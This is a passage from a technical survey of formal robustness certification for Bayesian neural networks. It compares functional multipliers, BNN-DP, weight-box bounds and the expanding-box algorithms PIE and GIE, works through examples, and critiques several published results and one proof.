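| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 57.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 79.6 | 87.4 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 39.4 | 42.4 |

LBP took about 17 seconds, and optimising the multipliers added almost nine minutes. The gain was smallest for the largest network. The multipliers depend on the activation ranges that LBP supplies, so very wide ranges also loosen the final bound. As in the 2020 experiments, the narrow posteriors and tiny input changes make these networks easy cases.

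Another test used images from outside the classes the network was trained on. A BNN should give no class a high probability on these images, so low confidence, meaning a low maximum class probability, can flag them. Such a detector is scored by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random image from the trained classes gets higher confidence than a random outside image. An attacker can slightly alter the outside images to raise the network's confidence, but upper bounds on that confidence guarantee a minimum AUC.

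For a dropout network with half a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10 and shown images from CIFAR-100, bound propagation alone guaranteed an AUC of 0%. Functional multipliers raised the guarantee to 29.5%, but only for changes of at most 0.001 per pixel. Attacks reduced the AUC to 67.4%, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. For a small BNN with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on digits and shown letters, the guarantee rose from 55.4% to 65.0% for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel.

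Berrada and colleagues also applied the method to an ordinary network with random noise in its input. Linear multipliers, which use only the mean of the noise, guaranteed an AUC of 5.6%. Adding an exponential term, which accounts for how quickly the probability of large noise falls, raised the guarantee to 23.2%. However, each new kind of multiplier requires its own way of computing the maxima.

### One layer at a time

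Adams and colleagues introduced the third method in *BNN-DP*. It averages over the weights of each layer before moving to the next, so it needs neither weight boxes nor a cut-off. The method uses dynamic programming (the DP in its name) to work backwards through the layers, as the reach-avoid calculation works backwards through time.

Let W_k be the random weights of layer k, and let z be the values that enter it, including a constant 1 for the bias. For a network with K hidden layers, define

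V_K(z) = E[h(W_K · z)],

V_(k−1)(z) = E[V_k(ReLU(W_(k−1) · z))],

where h is the identity for regression and softmax for classification. V_k(z) is the mean final answer if the values entering layer k are z, so V_0(x) is the BNN's averaged output at x. The recursion relies on the weights of different layers being independent, as they are under a mean-field posterior. These functions are also the ideal multipliers for the method of Berrada and colleagues. BNN-DP approximates them directly instead of searching among linear functions.

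Averaging over one layer is manageable because a weighted sum of normal variables is itself normal. For fixed z, a neuron's total input has mean m = Σ μ_j z_j and variance r² = Σ σ_j² z_j². The mean of its ReLU output then has an exact formula,

g(m, r) = m · Φ(m/r) + r · φ(m/r),

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. In the two-weight network at x = 1, m is 1 and r is 0.5, so g is 1.004. Multiplying by the mean of w₂ gives 2.008, the true value.

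The algorithm has to bound g over a region of inputs. Since g is convex, a tangent plane lies below it everywhere, and a plane through its highest corner points lies above it on the region. With one hidden layer and a regression output, this approximation is the only source of error.

In deeper networks, V_k is a complicated function of many activations, so the algorithm must also replace it with linear bounds. No linear function can follow V_k closely over an unlimited range, so the algorithm picks a box of activations that contains nearly all the probability, uses tight linear bounds inside it, and treats the rest separately. The contribution from outside the box is finite, unlike the last term of the weight-box bound, because the normal density falls much faster than a linear function grows.

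(The printed formula for this contribution is valid only if the cut-off lies above the mean, as it does in the upper tail. For a normal variable with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and a cut-off at 0, it gives at most 5.4 for a quantity that is actually 10.)

For classification, the algorithm divides the space of raw class scores in a similar way. Suppose that, with probability 0.99, the score for class A lies between 2 and 3 and the score for class B between 0 and 1. Within that box, the softmax probability of A is at least 0.731, so its mean is at least 0.99 × 0.731 = 0.724. This resembles the weight-box bound, but the box has one dimension per class instead of one per weight.

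Averaging early matters most in wide layers. Suppose a neuron receives 512 inputs equal to 1, and each weight has standard deviation σ. If every weight can deviate by 3σ, the neuron's total input can move by 1,536σ in either direction. But independent deviations mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only about 23σ. BNN-DP works with this smaller spread, while functional multipliers have to allow for the full range.

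The running time grows polynomially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. Splitting the activations further can tighten the bound, but the computation needed for this optional step grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments.

### How tight the bounds are

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with functional multipliers on regression and classification tasks. One regression task used Kin8nm, a dataset about the movements of a robot arm. These are the widths of the certified range for the mean output, averaged over 100 test points, so smaller is better:

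| Hidden layers | Input change | BNN-DP | Multipliers, cut-off at 5 | Multipliers, cut-off at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 neurons | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 9,421 | 2,716 |
| 3 × 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 3,441,471 | 21,877,545 |

BNN-DP took 13 seconds to compute on average, and the multipliers took between 7 and 8. With one hidden layer, the BNN-DP bounds hardly depended on the number of neurons. With three layers of 256 neurons, they were very loose too. On a task based on a noisy sine curve, the same architecture gave a range 14 units wide, too wide to be of practical use.

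The last row also suggests that the search for multipliers had not finished. With the same means, a posterior cut off at 3 standard deviations allows only a subset of the weights allowed by a cut-off at 5, so its best bound can't be wider, yet the published bound is six times as wide. The method of Berrada and colleagues can probably produce tighter bounds than these, though hardly tight enough to close such a large gap.

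On images, Adams and colleagues measured the largest change per pixel for which they could certify the decision. For digits and a network with one layer of 512 neurons, BNN-DP reached 0.0131 and the multiplier method about 0.007. With three layers of 64 neurons, BNN-DP reached 0.0032 and the multiplier method between 0.0014 and 0.0016. BNN-DP was also faster, taking about 22 seconds compared with more than 12 minutes, mainly because it bounds the softmax with simple intervals. Even the largest certified change, 0.0131, is only about three grey levels.

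The order reversed for convolutional networks. On Fashion-MNIST with one convolutional layer, BNN-DP certified changes of 0.00065, while the multipliers certified 0.00112 with a cut-off at 5 and 0.00122 with a cut-off at 3. BNN-DP was again much faster, taking 4 seconds rather than 5 to 9 minutes. Adams and colleagues attribute the larger certified changes to the part of the posterior that the cut-off removes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network has roughly 80,000 normally distributed weights, and a cut-off at 5 keeps about 95% of their joint distribution. BNN-DP's quicker treatment of softmax may lose more accuracy here.

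The BNN-DP paper does not test its method against weight boxes. It only remarks that dividing up the weight space limits the 2020 method to small networks or very narrow posteriors. The closest comparison to a direct test is the one with LBP in the digit experiments of Berrada and colleagues, where one large weight box did worse for every network. Wicker and colleagues accept that BNN-DP is more precise, but point out that it certifies only the averaged decision.

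### What averaging hides

That restriction arises because functional multipliers and BNN-DP first average over the weights at each input, which discards the information about which networks fail where. For the ten networks that each fail at a different input, BNN-DP could correctly find a mean of 0.9 at every input. The result would be the same if one network failed at all ten inputs and the other nine never failed. P_safe is 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Weight boxes can distinguish the two cases because each box contains the same networks for every input in T.

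Certificates for the full posterior also do not fully cover a deployed BNN that averages only a limited number of networks. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one's probability, averaged over the full posterior, is 0.1 higher than the other's. If the BNN averages 100 fresh draws, a standard inequality guarantees only that the chance of a wrong answer at a given input is at most 0.61. With 1,000 draws, the bound falls to 0.007. An attacker who knows which networks were drawn can also search for an input where their average gives the wrong answer. Drawing the networks once and certifying their average removes this uncertainty, but the certificate then applies only to those networks.

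## 2023–2024: upper bounds and larger case studies

A lower bound of 0.3 on P_safe may mean that the BNN is unsafe or only that the bound is loose. An upper bound can help distinguish these cases. If it is 0.35, the BNN is unsafe by almost any standard, but if it is 0.99, the bounds are too loose to tell. Wicker and colleagues added upper bounds to the weight-box method in their 2023 preprint, which also contains much larger case studies than the 2020 paper. A conference version with different experiments followed in 2024.

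### Boxes of unsafe networks

Let K be the set of all weight vectors whose networks violate the specification:

K = { w : f_w(x) ∉ S for some x ∈ T }.

Every weight vector lies either in K or in the safe set H, so P_safe = 1 − P(K). If K₁, K₂ and so on are boxes inside K that don't overlap, then

P_safe ≤ 1 − Σ P(K_i).

(Overlapping boxes need the same correction as in the lower bound.) To find such boxes, the algorithm repeats four steps:

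1. Draw a weight vector w′ from the posterior and build a box around it.
2. Attack the network with weights w′, using FGSM or PGD, to find an input x* in T with an unsafe output.
3. Propagate x* alone through the network, together with the whole weight box.
4. Keep the box if the entire range of outputs lies outside S.

A network is unsafe if it gives an unsafe output for even one input in T. So if some input x* in T leads to an unsafe output for every weight vector in the box, every network in the box is unsafe.

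In the two-weight network from the first section, f(x) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)), T is [0, 1] and outputs of at most 1 are safe. An unsafe network's output is largest at x = 1, so a good attack ends there. At x = 1, every network with both weights above 1 gives an output above 1, and these networks have a posterior probability of 0.0252. The box with w₁ above 2 and w₂ between 0.5 and 1 adds 0.0034, and the box with the two weights swapped adds the same amount. P_safe is therefore at most 0.968. The five safe boxes gave a lower bound of 0.919, and the true value is about 0.948. If the algorithm propagated all of T instead of x = 1, it could never certify a box as unsafe, because every network gives the safe output 0 at x = 0.

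Unlike in the 2019 experiments, a weak attack can make the result looser but not wrong, because step 3 proves the violation however the attack found the input.

Using one input for the whole box is a drawback when unsafe networks fail at different inputs. In the earlier example of ten networks, no single input makes two of them fail, so a box containing two could never pass step 4, even though both are unsafe. The algorithm would need a separate box for each network.

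With a list of HMC samples, there are no weight boxes to propagate, and each successful attack on a sampled network lowers the upper bound on P_safe. For example, if the verifier proves 120 of 200 equally weighted networks safe, attacks succeed against 50, and 30 remain undecided, P_safe is between 0.60 and 0.75.

Wicker and colleagues also tested their bounds by attacking the averaged prediction for one handwritten digit 100 times, with 25 PGD steps each time. Every result fell between the two certified bounds. A result outside them would have exposed an error, but loose bounds pass this test easily.

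### Collision avoidance over the whole input space

The largest case study used a horizontal collision avoidance system (HCAS), related to the vertical system in the 2020 experiments. HCAS advises a pilot to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Following the original design, Wicker and colleagues split the training data into 40 sets and trained a BNN with 125 hidden neurons on each, using variational online Gauss–Newton (VOGN), a form of variational inference.

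They then divided the input space into 1.8 million small regions. For each region, they bounded the probability that a sampled network gives the correct advisory throughout. They called a region safe if the lower bound exceeded 0.98 and unsafe if the upper bound was below 0.05. 74.0% of the regions were certified safe, 20.6% were certified unsafe, and 5.9% were neither. (These shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the published total for one advisory is about 11,000 regions too small.) The computation took 61 hours in parallel and would have taken about 11 days in series.

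Without upper bounds, the last two groups would have looked the same. If the published figures are right, the upper bounds show that most of the regions that failed certification are really unsafe. The figures are doubtful, because the stated settings are the same ones that didn't fit the decision bounds in the previous section.

Strong turns had the worst results. Only 53.4% of the regions requiring a strong left turn were certified safe, and 34.0% were certified unsafe. For strong right turns, the figures were 55.0% and 37.0%. Wicker and colleagues suspect that the BNNs had too few examples of these manoeuvres, and suggest collecting more data or using the robust training of 2021.

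The BNNs were 92% accurate, and Wicker and colleagues conclude from this that roughly 18% of the decisions were correct but not robust. Their figure counts every undecided region as a failure. If the accuracy applies to the same regions, the certified figures are consistent with any share from about 13% to 18%.

Some of the unsafe regions may also lie on the border between two advisories. A network has to switch between them somewhere, and if it switches slightly inside a region instead of at the edge, the region counts as unsafe. P_safe does not distinguish this failure from a wrong turn in the middle of a dangerous encounter, which matters more.

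### Safe and unsafe radii

Enlarging the input region can only lower P_safe, so the lower and upper bounds on P_safe give a range for the radius at which it drops below a chosen threshold. The range runs from the safe radius, the largest at which the lower bound is still above the threshold, to the unsafe radius, the smallest at which the upper bound is below it.

Wicker and colleagues applied this to two regression problems, with a threshold of 0.7. One BNN predicts the strength of concrete from eight factors, such as its ingredients and age. The other predicts the energy output of a power plant from environmental conditions and plant settings. Both have one hidden layer of 100 neurons. For concrete, the safe radius was typically about 0.03 and the unsafe radius about 0.06. For the power plant, they were about 0.18 and just under 0.32. Computing each bound took less than two seconds.

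The preprint describes the concrete BNN as more robust, but these radii indicate that the power plant BNN is. The concrete BNN does have tighter bounds, with a gap of 0.03 compared with about 0.14 for the power plant.

On handwritten digits, the gap between the safe and unsafe radii widened as the networks became wider or deeper, mostly because the unsafe radius rose sharply with extra layers while the safe radius was more stable. A wide gap reflects looser bounds and doesn't show that deeper BNNs are less safe.

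### Certifying that a BNN is uncertain

A specification can also require the BNN to be uncertain about an unfamiliar image. T then contains all slightly changed versions of the image, and S contains the predictions in which every class probability is below a threshold. Upper bounds on the averaged class probabilities can prove that the BNN meets this specification. Wicker and colleagues certify each image separately, whereas Berrada and colleagues had earlier certified how well low confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images overall.

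A BNN digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, tested on 1,000 pictures of clothing, never gave any class a probability above about 0.25 on the unaltered pictures. With a threshold of 0.4, it was guaranteed to remain uncertain for changes of up to 0.06 per pixel, but not for changes of 0.10. On digits, the lower bound on the correct class's probability stayed above 0.5 on average for changes of up to 0.075 per pixel. Robust training helped with both results.

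Averaged confidence can be low because each network is unsure or because the networks are confident but disagree. The preprint proposes using P_safe to detect disagreement, which reflects a lack of knowledge. If the upper bound on P_safe is low for every class, no class can be the answer that most of the networks give.

This reasoning works if T is a single input, but it can fail if T is a region. Suppose all the networks are practically identical and switch from class A to class B halfway across T. The networks agree at every input, but P_safe is zero for both classes because no network gives the same answer throughout T. Proving disagreement would require bounding the share of networks that prefer each class at the same input.

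### Traffic signs: accuracy or certificates

The largest network in the preprint has about 471,000 weights and distinguishes 50 km/h speed limit signs from construction signs in full-colour images. After ordinary training it was 98% accurate, but Wicker and colleagues couldn't certify any images. After robust training they certified the decision for 53.8% of 250 test images, for changes of up to two grey levels per pixel (ε = 2/255). Accuracy fell to 72%, however, which they concede is too low for deployment.

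The 53.8% is also less impressive because there are only two classes. If both were equally common, a network that always answered "speed limit" would be certifiably correct on half the images.

They also certified uncertainty on 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. The preprint's text gives the threshold as 0.55, which is strict for two classes because one of them always has a probability of at least 0.5, but an illustration uses 0.75. Here too, an inaccurate BNN has an advantage, because a network whose predictions are uncertain on every input passes every such test.

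### X-rays and a second set of traffic signs

In the 2024 version, Wicker and colleagues drop the regression problems and the survey of 1.8 million regions. They compare ordinary and robust training more systematically and add medical images.

The digit experiments used three kinds of variational inference on networks with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. With ordinary training, only low values of P_safe could be certified, even for changes of 0.001 per pixel. With robust training, the bounds were still useful at 0.1. Bayes by Backprop had the lowest bounds of the three, probably because its posterior was wider, which makes the weight boxes wider too.

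A second test varied the width and depth of the networks. After ordinary training, and with pixel changes of 0.001 as before, the lower bound was above 0.7 for every network with one hidden layer but fell in deeper ones. Those values above 0.7 are hard to reconcile with the low values in the first test, unless the two tests used different margins or numbers of boxes. After robust training, the bounds began to fall only in wide networks with three layers, even though the pixel changes were 30 times as large.

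The medical images were chest X-rays, which a BNN had to classify as normal or as showing pneumonia. The researchers trained it on the same images at several resolutions, always with robust training. The certified lower bounds for the averaged decision fell steeply as the resolution rose. They were still useful at 128 × 128 pixels (more than 16,000 inputs), but not at 224 × 224, a common size for image classifiers.

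They also tested the X-ray BNN on images of digits and clothing, counting it as uncertain when it gave both diagnoses a probability below 0.8. For very small changes to the images, they could certify uncertainty for far more of the digits than of the clothing, so a certificate for one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence about another.

The new traffic-sign BNN distinguishes three classes and reached 96% accuracy with robust training, well above the earlier 72%. But its guarantees cover only changes of up to about 0.001 per pixel, roughly an eighth of the change in the preprint. This is about a quarter of a grey level, as in the 2020 tests of deeper networks. The two results are not strictly comparable because the networks and classes differ, but neither combines high accuracy with protection against changes of practical size.

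### Variational and Monte Carlo posteriors

In the preprint's tests of averaged decisions on HCAS, the lower bounds were higher on average for the HMC posterior than for the variational one. Wicker and colleagues see this as further evidence that HMC gives more robust BNNs. However, they also used a wider prior for HMC, with a variance of 2.5 instead of 0.5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inference method.

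The bounds varied more from input to input with HMC than with variational inference. The gap between the upper and lower bounds never exceeded about 0.16 with variational inference but reached 0.72 for a few inputs with HMC. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to greater uncertainty where data are scarce. HMC samples have no weight margin, so these gaps must arise because some networks' outputs vary widely over the input region or because the propagation overestimates that variation.

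In the 2024 experiments, the researchers averaged the lower bounds on P_safe over 1,000 HCAS test inputs. With variational inference and robust training, one box with a suitable margin was enough for an average bound of 0.8. HMC needed many more samples, because each holds only a small, fixed share of the probability. If a posterior consists of 100 equally weighted samples, checking 20 of them can prove a lower bound of at most 0.2.

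### Fairness between similar people

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Doherty, Wicker and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, apply this to a BNN's averaged prediction π(x). The BNN is fair if

|π(x′) − π(x″)| ≤ δ for all x′ and x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε.

The distance d gives little weight to features closely tied to a sensitive attribute such as gender, so two people who differ mainly in those features count as similar. For one fixed person, fairness resembles decision robustness, where T contains everyone similar to that person and S contains the predictions within δ of that person's. However, fairness has to hold for every possible person at once.

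For ordinary networks, *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) certifies fairness by bounding the largest difference in output over all similar pairs. For BNNs, Doherty and colleagues only estimate this difference. For each randomly chosen person, they use modified FGSM and PGD attacks to look for a similar person with a very different prediction, and they report the largest difference found. The Chernoff bound limits the error from sampling people, but it can't show that the attacks found the worst differences. It also allows a small share of people to have larger differences than the one reported.

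They tested networks on two sets of US census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. BNNs trained with HMC were much fairer than ordinary networks in nearly every comparison, and those trained with variational inference were fairer in most. In one test, averaging 50 HMC samples halved the measured bias compared with using a single sample. Averaging separately trained ordinary networks made almost no difference.

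Part of this effect is probably real, because differences between the sampled networks can cancel in the average. But part may come from the attack, which averages the gradients of the separate networks' losses. Feng and colleagues later identified this as one of the faults in attacks on BNNs. If averaging more networks weakens the attack, the BNN will look fairer than it is.

### Explanations that survive an update

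A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a model to give a different answer. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that a slightly higher income would have been enough. If the bank retrains its model, the applicant may return with that income and be rejected again. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, look for explanations that remain valid after such an update.

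Their method searches for an altered input to which the BNN gives the desired class with an averaged probability of at least 1 − δ. It also favours inputs on which the sampled networks agree and which look like real data. Let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new posterior from the old one. Duell and Fan prove that after the update, the probability of the desired class is at least

1 − δ − 2√(KL/2).

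If the probability was 0.95 before the update, it stays above 0.5 as long as the KL divergence is below about 0.101. A second theorem limits how much the variance between the networks can grow.

The factor 2 is larger than necessary. A standard inequality limits the change in the mean of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 to at most √(KL/2), so the correct limit for KL in this example is about 0.405.

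The guarantee covers only small updates, because KL divergence adds up over all the weights. In a mean-field posterior with 1,000 weights and unchanged standard deviations, KL reaches 0.101 if every mean moves by 0.014 standard deviations. Duell and Fan tested the bound on breast cancer data by adding 1% of the training data at a time and updating only the last layer, with a very low learning rate. In five updates, the probability never fell by more than 0.0024, while the theorem allowed drops of up to about 0.03.

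The guarantee also depends on the starting probability, which the method estimates by sampling. A certified lower bound on the averaged decision could replace this estimate. Nobody can compute the KL divergence until the new posterior exists, so the bank can't promise in advance that an explanation will still hold after the next update.

The method did well at finding explanations in most tests. With BNNs for handwritten digits, 98.2% of its altered images were classified as the desired class, compared with 96.0% and 67.6% for two earlier Bayesian methods. On a spam email dataset, it did slightly worse than both, at 96.0%.

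The inequality behind the theorem also applies to P_safe, because P_safe is the average of a quantity that is 1 for safe networks and 0 for unsafe ones. An update can therefore lower P_safe by at most √(KL/2). Weight boxes allow a more direct calculation. Their safety doesn't depend on the posterior, so a developer can keep the old boxes after an update and recompute only their probability mass.

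## 2024: a correction, and boxes that grow to fit

The code that Wicker and colleagues released in 2020 overstates P_safe. Batten and colleagues discovered this when they ran it as the baseline for two new algorithms. The corrected method certifies much less than its first results suggested, mainly because real networks have so many weights. The new algorithms recover part of the difference by fitting the size of each weight box to the specification.

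### Merging one weight at a time

The total probability mass of a set of separate boxes is the sum of the masses of the individual boxes, and each box's mass is the product of the interval probabilities of its weights. The code instead merges the intervals from all the safe boxes for each weight, computes the probability of each merged interval, and multiplies these probabilities together.

Suppose a network has two standard normal weights, and two boxes have passed the safety check, [0, 1] × [0, 1] and [−1, 0] × [−1, 0]. Each has mass 0.341 × 0.341, or 0.1165, and they touch only at a corner, so their total mass is 0.233. The code merges the two intervals for each weight into [−1, 1], which has probability 0.683. Multiplying the probabilities for w₁ and w₂ gives 0.466, twice the correct figure. This is the mass of the whole square from −1 to 1, including two smaller squares that have not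 been checked, [0, 1] × [−1, 0] and [−1, 0] × [0, 1], which make up half of it.

Those squares may contain unsafe networks. For example, if the network computes w₁x − w₂x for x between 0 and 1, and outputs between −1 and 1 are safe, then both boxes are safe, but the weights (1, −1) give an output of 2 at x = 1. Adding the safe boxes [1, 2] × [1, 2] and [−2, −1] × [−2, −1] brings the correct total to 0.270. For all four boxes, the code would return 0.911, which is not a valid lower bound because the true P_safe is only 0.52.

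The error grows quickly with the number of weights. Suppose there are n standard normal weights and two boxes, one with the interval [0, 1] for every weight and the other with [−1, 0]. The correct mass is 2 × 0.341ⁿ, but the code returns 0.683ⁿ. This overstates the mass by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 512 for ten weights. The code gives the correct mass if only one box passes, or if the boxes differ in the interval of just one weight.

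If 1,000 boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations pass the check in a network with 7,000 weights, roughly the size of the 2020 collision-avoidance network, they together hold at most about 10⁻³⁵ of the posterior. But for each weight, the 1,000 intervals together cover nearly all of its distribution, so the code's rule gives a safety probability of about 0.9997.

The coding error does not affect the 2020 theorem, because Wicker and colleagues require that the boxes not overlap and add up their masses. Batten and colleagues also regard the method as correct. To confirm that the code was wrong, they asked two machine learning experts to review that part without suggesting that it might contain an error. Both identified the same mistake.

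The 2024 conference version by Wicker and colleagues cites Batten and colleagues but does not mention the correction. It describes their approach as based on mixed-integer linear programming, although both of their new algorithms use linear bound propagation (LBP).

### How much survived

For the BNN with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, Wicker and colleagues had reported bounds above 0.9 for more than half of the digits they tested, which may well be true. With the corrected code and a carefully tuned margin, Batten and colleagues got an average bound of 0.72.

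The correction weakens the claim about the BNN with two layers of 512 neurons more. The claim was that its average bound was within 5% of an estimate from sampled networks, but the corrected average is 22%. The corrected bound could be that close to the estimate only if most of the images were fragile under changes of 0.001 per pixel. That is unlikely, since Berrada and colleagues certified the averaged decision of the same BNN for 87.4% of their images, with the posterior cut off at 3 standard deviations.

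(The measures differ slightly. Batten and colleagues appear to require the correct class, while the 2020 experiments required whichever class the BNN had predicted. With an accuracy of 82%, this can explain only part of the difference.)

### The price of many weights

With 1,000 weights, even a centred box with a margin of 3 standard deviations holds under 8% of the mass, but widening it solves this surprisingly quickly. These margins are enough to hold 90% of a mean-field Gaussian posterior:

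| Number of weights | Box centred on the mean | Box around a random draw (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Multiplying the number of weights by a thousand increases the required margin by only about a third, because the tails of a normal distribution shrink so quickly.

The more serious problem is proving that such a wide box is safe. The worst-case shift in a neuron's total grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the total's standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose the earlier neuron, with 512 inputs equal to 1, now has a standard deviation of 0.01 for each weight. At a margin of 5.3, the safety check has to allow for a shift of up to 27 in the neuron's total, about 120 times the total's standard deviation of 0.23.

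The error bounds grow in later layers. If each of the 512 neurons in one layer can be off by 27, and they feed the next layer through weights of size 0.05, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an error bound of nearly 700 for each neuron in the next layer.

The standard deviations in the 2020 digit experiments are about 0.00001, so the same neuron moves by at most 0.027, and the error passed to the next layer is about 0.7. These BNNs are therefore an easy case, but their corrected results are still low.

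Batten and colleagues acknowledge that the same difficulty affects their own algorithms, which rely on verifying single large boxes. Loose propagation can prevent this verification, and propagation gets looser as networks grow.

### The collision-avoidance figures of 2023

The same arithmetic conflicts with the largest case study in the 2023 preprint. In that study, Wicker and colleagues certified 74% of 1.8 million regions as safe, with lower bounds on P_safe above 0.98. They report using five boxes and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. With four inputs, 125 hidden neurons and five possible advisories, each BNN has 1,255 weights, including biases.

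Under a mean-field Gaussian posterior, the probability that one weight falls within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean is 0.98758. The best possible box of that width therefore holds

0.98758¹²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.00000015

of the posterior. Five such boxes hold less than one millionth, even if they don't overlap and all pass the check. Boxes around random draws hold far less. So the stated settings cannot produce a lower bound of 0.98. Reaching it would take more than six million boxes as good as the best one, or a single centred box with a margin of about 4.3.

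The upper bounds have the same problem, because an upper bound is below 0.05 only if the unsafe boxes hold more than 95% of the posterior. With the stated settings, all 1.8 million regions should have been undecided.

This argument would not apply to HMC samples, because they have no weight margin. But Wicker and colleagues calculate the computing time for these results from the average time for the variational posterior, so the results evidently come from that Gaussian posterior. With the roughly 5,000 parameters they count, each box would have even less mass.

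Merging the intervals weight by weight, as the 2020 code did, would not explain the figures by itself. With five boxes of this width and 1,255 weights, that rule gives about 0.09 on average. The stated settings are inconsistent with the published percentages, but the arithmetic does not show which is wrong.

Several other results in the preprint conflict with their settings in the same way:

| BNN | Approximate number of weights | Boxes and margin | Largest possible total mass |
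|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | 1,000 | 10 boxes, 2 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Handwritten digits | 102,000 | 5 boxes, 2.5 | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |
| Traffic signs | 471,000 | 3 boxes, 3 | below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ |

Wicker and colleagues report lower bounds on P_safe above 0.7 for the concrete data. For the digits and traffic signs, they bound the averaged decision. In that case, the lower bound on a class's probability cannot exceed the mass of the boxes, so it should have been practically zero for every image.

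In the conference version, Wicker and colleagues report an average lower bound of 0.8 from a single box, without stating its margin. That bound is at least possible. If the collision-avoidance BNN again has 1,255 weights, a box around a random draw needs a margin of about 5.3 to contain 0.8 of the posterior on average.

### Boxes that expand

The 2020 algorithm uses the same margin for every box, although the best margin differs from image to image. Batten and colleagues instead let the boxes grow.

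Their simpler algorithm is called Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE). It draws a weight vector w from the posterior and checks the box

[w − λσ, w + λσ],

where σ contains the posterior standard deviations and λ is a small step. If the box passes, the algorithm checks the box with margin 2λ, then 3λ, and so on. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last box that passed. It then repeats the process for the next draw.

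Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) also lets the box grow faster in directions that look safe. The specification has the form a · y ≥ b. For a classifier, a · y could be the score of the correct class minus that of a rival. The algorithm computes the gradient of a · f_w(x) with respect to the weights, which shows how a small change in each weight affects that lead. At every step, the upper and lower ends of a weight's interval move as follows:

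| Gradient for the weight | Upper end moves by | Lower end moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | λσ(1 + ρ) | λσ |
| Negative | λσ | λσ(1 + ρ) |
| Zero | λσ(1 + ρ) | λσ(1 + ρ) |

The number ρ controls how much faster the box grows on the favourable side. Zero gradients are common in ReLU networks because, when a neuron is switched off, small changes to the weights that feed it have no effect on the output.

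The gradient is only a guide, because it describes small changes around one draw and one input, while wide boxes contain networks in which different neurons are active. Every box still has to pass the propagation check, so a misleading gradient can lower the bound but can't make it false.

The two-weight network f(x) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)) makes the difference visible. As before, both weights are standard normal, x lies between 0 and 1, and outputs of at most 1 are safe. With λ = 0.25, ρ = 1 and IBP as the check, two draws give these boxes:

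| Draw (w₁, w₂) | Method | Final box | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | fixed margin of 0.25 | [0.25, 0.75] × [0.25, 0.75] | 0.031 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | PIE | [0, 1] × [0, 1] | 0.117 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | GIE | [−0.5, 1] × [−0.5, 1] | 0.284 |
| (−1, 0.5) | fixed margin of 0.25 | [−1.25, −0.75] × [0.25, 0.75] | 0.021 |
| (−1, 0.5) | PIE | [−2.5, 0.5] × [−1, 2] | 0.561 |
| (−1, 0.5) | GIE | [−2.5, 0.5] × [−1, 2] | 0.561 |

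At (0.5, 0.5), raising either weight moves the output towards the limit, so GIE extends the box downwards twice as fast. At (−1, 0.5), the inner neuron is off and both gradients are zero, so GIE expands equally in all directions and reaches the same box as PIE in half as many steps.

### The proof, and a gap in it

Batten and colleagues state that neither algorithm does worse than the fixed boxes of 2020 if all use the same draws. For PIE, this follows because its first box around each draw is the fixed box with margin λ. If that box passes, PIE keeps it or a larger box that contains it. The safe set that PIE finds therefore contains every fixed box that passed, and its mass is at least as large.

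The result applies to methods that use the same λ. With a step of λ = 1, PIE would stop at a margin of 1 around the draw (−1, 0.5), because the box with margin 2 is unsafe. The box it keeps would hold a mass of 0.298, while a box with a fixed margin of 1.5 would pass the check and hold 0.561. A small step limits this loss but takes more checks.

Batten and colleagues say only that the proof for GIE is similar, but the argument fails for GIE. The first box GIE checks is larger than the fixed one because it includes the extra growth on the favourable side. If this larger box fails, GIE keeps nothing, even when the fixed box would have passed. With λ = 1.5 and ρ = 1, GIE's first box around (−1, 0.5) is [−4, 2] × [−2.5, 3.5]. This box is unsafe, so GIE contributes no mass, while the fixed box holds 0.561. Batten and colleagues note that too large a ρ can make GIE worse than PIE, but the same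 problem undermines their comparison with fixed boxes.

To restore the guarantee, the algorithm can check the plain box with margin λ whenever the first GIE box fails, and keep the plain box if it passes. This repair adds at most one check per draw. The bounds that GIE computes are valid with or without it.

### Results with equal computation

A comparison with the same draws favours the new algorithms, because they carry out many more checks per draw. In the experiments, Batten and colleagues therefore gave all three methods the same number of LBP checks per image. They also searched for the best fixed margin for the 2020 method. The average certified lower bounds on P_safe, in per cent, were:

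| Network | Change per pixel | Accuracy | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 neurons | 0.025 | 96 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 94 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 94 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 92 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
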